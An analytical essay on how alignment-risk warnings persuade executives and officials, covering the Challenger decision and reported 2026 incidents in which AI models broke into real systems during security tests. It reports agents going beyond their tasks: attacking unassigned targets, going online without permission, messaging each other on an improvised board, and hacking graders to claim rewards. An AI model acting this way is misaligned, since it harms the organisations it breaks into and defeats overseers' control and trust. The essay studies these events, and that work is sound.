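No controlled trial appears to have tested messages about alignment risk on executives. Chief executives are even harder to recruit than legislators, and few would agree to be randomly assigned a warning. The evidence about them comes instead from studies of how employees persuade managers, surveys of company boards, the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the events of 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

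### Raising a concern inside a company

In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford used the term "issue selling" for employees' efforts to draw senior managers' attention to a problem. Managers can attend to only a few issues at once, so concerns compete, and employees who push one risk their reputations. Dutton and Ashford proposed, as hypotheses for others to test, that success would depend partly on how the employee describes the issue, whether colleagues join in, and whether the issue is raised privately or in a meeting.

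Most of the later tests that bear on AI compare business arguments with moral ones. In a conference talk, Mayer (2016) cited research from 1989 and 2006 in which managers and employees tended not to mention morality when they tried to influence each other. In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) examined whether managers and employees were right to avoid it.

The University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* (2019) describes two of the surveys. In one, researchers asked 141 working adults about times when they had raised a social issue, such as poverty or the environment, with management. In the other, 88 employees described how they had argued, and their managers rated how persuasive they were and reported whether the organization had acted. Moral arguments tied to the company's mission worked better than business arguments or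 moral arguments without that link. Mayer thinks unlinked moral arguments may remind managers that the issue is irrelevant to the company's work. The successful arguments seemed to work because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing.

Surveys like these cannot show that the argument persuaded anyone, because employees choose their own arguments, and it is easier to link an issue to the company's mission when the company already cares about it. An experiment could settle this, but the accounts of the one Mayer and colleagues ran are hard to reconcile. According to the University of Michigan, 170 adults who imagined themselves as supervisors found a business argument for green technology more persuasive than a moral one. The paper's abstract, however, lists the experiment among the studies that support moral language. Both accounts could be true if the moral argument was more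 persuasive only when it mentioned the mission. Either way, the participants were not executives, so the result may not apply to them.

These findings suggest that a warning will suit some companies better than others. An engineer at a company founded to build AI safely can point out that a release would break the company's promise. An engineer at a bank that uses AI agents has no such promise to cite and might do better to start with the bank's duty to protect customers' money.

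Anger can make advocates less liked even when they persuade people. *Ethical champions, emotions, framing, and team ethical decision making* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a person in each of several teams to argue for the ethical choice in a business decision. The teams then chose more ethically, apparently because they noticed the ethical question. Angry and sympathetic advocates both succeeded, but teammates disliked the angry ones more. Being disliked matters more for an engineer who expects to raise five more concerns this year than for someone in a one-hour experiment.

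### What boards do with cyber risk

Boards have heard warnings about cyberattacks for years, and most directors cannot check the technical claims. In 2022 the security company Proofpoint and researchers at MIT surveyed 600 directors for *Cybersecurity: The 2022 Board Perspective*. About 65% thought their organization was at risk of a serious cyberattack within a year, and 47% thought it was unprepared for one. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in finding worried directors. Still, the answers suggest that many boards had accepted the warning but had not done enough about it.

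This may be partly because directors seldom speak to the people who understand the risk. Lucia Milică and Keri Pearlson reported in *Boards Are Having the Wrong Conversations About Cybersecurity* (2023) that fewer than half of the directors surveyed served on boards that dealt regularly with the company's head of security. Nearly a third saw that person only at board presentations.

Boards seem to respond more strongly to an attack on their own company. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that companies that lost customers' financial data tended to cut the chief executive's bonus and strengthen their risk management. However, an attack also brings lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, and a board could tighten its controls because of those pressures without changing its estimate of the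 risk.

### *Challenger* and the burden of proof

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to about 22°F overnight. They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals in the boosters' joints, because cold rubber is slower to close a gap. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had left soot beyond one of the seals. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

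Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to delaying the launch. One said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, a remark he later said was taken out of context. The engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked, and another participant pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch. The next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people aboard.

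Several people on the call testified before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Boisjoly said that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. Lund agreed, saying "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and added that he had not noticed the reversal until days later. Five of the joints held even on *Challenger*, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that nobody could have proved that the launch was unsafe.

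The engineers did have enough data for a rough estimate of the risk. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used the records of 23 earlier flights, including those with no seal damage, which had been largely left out of the discussion that night. Seven flights had seal damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, that would happen only about once in 250 tries. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, the approximate launch temperature, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

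With a 13% chance of failure, nobody could have proved either that the shuttle would fail or that it was safe, so the decision depended on who had to provide the proof. Someone who warns an executive about AI is often in Boisjoly's position, because the company will release the model unless somebody shows a reason not to. It would help to agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough to delay a release. An engineer should also give a rough probability with a range, since "I can't quantify it" is easy to dismiss.

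The warning also failed to reach top managers. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, phoned the shuttle program's manager that night about rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals because he considered the matter resolved at his own level. At five the next morning, the director of the Marshall center heard that some people at Thiokol had been concerned but that everyone now agreed to launch. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. NASA's safety staff could not object on the call because no one had thought to invite them.

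The commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that NASA would almost certainly have postponed the launch if its senior officials had known all the facts. Those officials had a strong incentive to say so afterwards. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. But in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that years of flights with harmless seal damage had taught both engineers and managers to regard the damage as normal. NASA had waived its restriction on launches with this seal problem six times in a row. If Vaughan is right, better communication on the evening before the launch might not have prevented it.

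Money may also have influenced the decision. According to the Online Ethics Center's case study, Thiokol's managers feared that the company would lose its position as NASA's only supplier of the boosters. Jerry Mason, the manager who asked Lund to change hats, denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him.

### The summer and fall of 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported a break-in. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models had caused it during a test of their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). A week later, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

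Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta disclosed a case in August, and Google disclosed one in September.

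On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). On August 26, it published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which it called a "warning shot," according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined him. OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

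In October, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Executives and officials who had heard warnings for years now had real incidents to consider, which makes this a rough natural test. But it is hard to separate the causes, because the incidents, the employees' letter, a resignation, legal investigations, faster AI progress and an election campaign all came within about four months.

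### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in, according to the company's technical report, which Sabin (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. About two months earlier, an internal team had noticed AI agents leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board and going online without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

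As with *Challenger*, the people who first saw the problem decided that it did not need to be escalated. Hindsight makes such decisions look worse than they were. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the staff had investigated and found harmless.

The August pause is good evidence that the incident changed OpenAI's conduct. Pausing put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since the company also delayed the release of its Astra model while its competitors kept working. The employees' letter is a less likely cause, because it did not ask any company to stop training.

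Fear of liability probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause training that August. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena only after the pause had begun, so the subpoena cannot have caused it. But OpenAI's lawyers would hardly have needed a subpoena to see the legal risk, because the company's software had broken into another firm. Either fear of lawsuits alone or fear of losing control of its models might have led a company to stop training.

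The September pause had a clearer trigger, and OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It has also introduced safety cases, which require developers to argue from evidence that a system is safe. Boisjoly thought the burden of proof should fall this way. OpenAI wrote this account itself, and it has not yet had a strong commercial reason to ignore the procedures.

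None of this shows that OpenAI's executives now think catastrophe is more likely. Executives can tighten security after a break-in without accepting the rest of the argument for alignment risk. But OpenAI did accept part of that argument in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which discusses the causes under headings that include misalignment in training and evaluation.

### What changed at Anthropic and Microsoft

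Amodei already took the risk seriously, but he used to doubt that slowing AI development would help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that in 2023 he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act on their own or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them for alignment risks seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

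He said two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him because agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

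His earlier objection therefore depended on a condition, and he changed his position when he thought the condition no longer held. Asking executives what would have to happen before they supported a delay could show whether their objections are also conditional. If nothing would change their minds, further evidence about AI models is unlikely to help.

Insiders' warnings are a competing explanation. Amodei published the essay days after an employee resigned over safety concerns, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter and linked to it. One of Anthropic's co-founders had signed that letter, so the concern had allies at the top of the company, as Dutton and Ashford would have advised. The letter clearly influenced Amodei's wording, but it is harder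 to say whether it influenced his beliefs, since he had written about the same dangers for years.

Competition is another possible explanation. If every company slows down together, the leading companies stay ahead, and Amodei says that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up a commercial advantage. A critic could reasonably see self-interest in that. The November delay is harder to explain by competition because it applied only to Anthropic.

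Amodei said Anthropic would pause pretraining for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

People disagree about how much the delay mattered. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right, because a delay can hurt one company's sales while hardly slowing the field. Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible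 while governments negotiate an international agreement.

Caution may also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about this reason, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story. If his account is accurate, employees can change an executive's conduct without changing the executive's mind about the risk.

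A company can still make its warning more credible by giving something up. In the source-reliability model, a warning is more persuasive if an unreliable speaker would be unlikely to give it. A company that wanted only publicity would be more likely to publish an essay than to postpone its next product. The same reasoning counts against the way Amodei's essays open. Both begin with the benefits of AI, and a listener who already distrusts the company would expect it to praise its own technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Amodei asserts AI's potential instead of arguing for it.

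The other chief executives who endorsed the September call risked less by doing so. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, as the employees' letter explains, so an executive can sincerely support a slowdown for everyone and keep training at full speed until it happens.

Nadella's comparison requires listeners to accept less than a warning about superintelligence does. Companies already limit what employees can access, monitor unusual activity and require a second person to approve risky actions. An executive who accepts that a trusted employee might make a mistake or work for someone else can apply the same precautions to a model without deciding whether it has its own goals. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he also said an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

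Microsoft sells security software, so the comparison also suits its business. Its conduct is harder to judge. In September it had published a draft code that prioritizes human control over a model's capability, but THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the company was not yet using the code in training. Executives outside the AI industry might find Nadella's comparison persuasive, but nobody has tested it on them.

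### The White House

President Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay and after most of the companies' disclosures. He told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over." The incidents had evidently not persuaded him, at least in public. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) says Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

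Basu's explanation is that AI appealed to nearly everything Trump cares about: a race with China that America was winning, a construction boom, a rising stock market and a place in history. The people asking him to slow down were the kind of experts he had long opposed. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election season. Someone who believes this will see each new warning as further evidence of coordination.

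The administration's position then appeared to soften. On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration had begun calling all AI "Super Intelligence," according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so using the term was not an admission that AI might become more capable than people. But Amodei says the accord supported steps similar to his proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies. He also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

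In September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" had to be managed carefully, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

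The incidents alone are a weak explanation for the change after September 14, because most of them were public before he called the danger a hoax. Officials may have learned more in private, but there is no public evidence that this influenced him.

Pressure from the companies fits the timing better. By mid-September the heads of several leading AI firms were asking for restraint, and a voluntary accord let the White House respond without a new law. The accord also suited companies that preferred commitments to penalties. The talks with China may also have helped, since a shared hotline makes it a little harder to argue that only America would take precautions.

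The midterm elections on November 3 gave the president another reason to sound more careful. Republican attorneys general were among the state officials who had asked OpenAI to preserve its records, so Republicans could not leave the issue to Democrats. The president spoke more sharply against regulation after the vote, which fits this explanation. But the administration did not drop the accord after the election. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that on December 3 the administration announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The December deadline suggests that the accord was not meant only for the campaign.

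Trump's words about guardrails changed, and so did some of the government's conduct, but the commitments remain voluntary and he still opposes strict regulation. There is little evidence about his beliefs. He could think that an AI takeover is a hoax and still want guardrails against cyberattacks or fraud, so his statements in September and November do not strictly contradict each other. Solution aversion would explain why he found the risk easier to discuss once the remedy was voluntary. A decision that required him to sacrifice something, such as supporting a law that delayed an American company's model, would be better evidence that his beliefs had changed.

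### Objections that survived the incidents

The incidents answered some of the skeptics' objections much better than others:

| Objection | After the incidents |
|---|---|
| Models misbehave only in invented scenarios | Largely answered, because the models entered real companies' systems |
| A model does only what its developers tell it to do | Answered, because agents attacked targets nobody had assigned |
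| The company would notice and stop it | Weakened, because OpenAI's staff noticed and let the test continue |
| Companies stage these stories as advertising | Weakened, because Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI took responsibility |
| The damage would never be catastrophic | Survives, because the economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt |
| Slowing down would help China | Survives, because the incidents have no bearing on what China would do |
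| The proposed rules would benefit the companies that propose them | Survives, because a real danger can still be useful to an established company |

A technical skeptic can still challenge the first answer. OpenAI says its models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, so they were already looking for ways to break into computers. The skeptic can argue that the incident was a failure to contain a hacking program, and that it is weak evidence about models that write reports or answer customers.

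The reply is that the models went beyond what anyone had asked, and that training may have taught them to. Sabin reports that in one training run, agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit. This is much stronger evidence for the early steps of the argument for alignment risk, about what training rewards and what a system learns from it, than for the claim that people would fail to stop a more capable system.

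That last step now matters most for many skeptics. A listener who accepts the other steps may still expect people to stop such a system, and another break-in with little damage might not change their mind. They would need evidence of how well companies can detect and halt a system that is trying to evade them, such as results from tests in which outside evaluators choose the conditions.

The charge of self-interest is more political. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture," meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic partly answered the charge by deciding to follow some of its proposals before any law required it. The rules could still be harder on smaller competitors, depending on what compliance would cost them. Legislators can ask someone other than Anthropic to estimate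 that cost.
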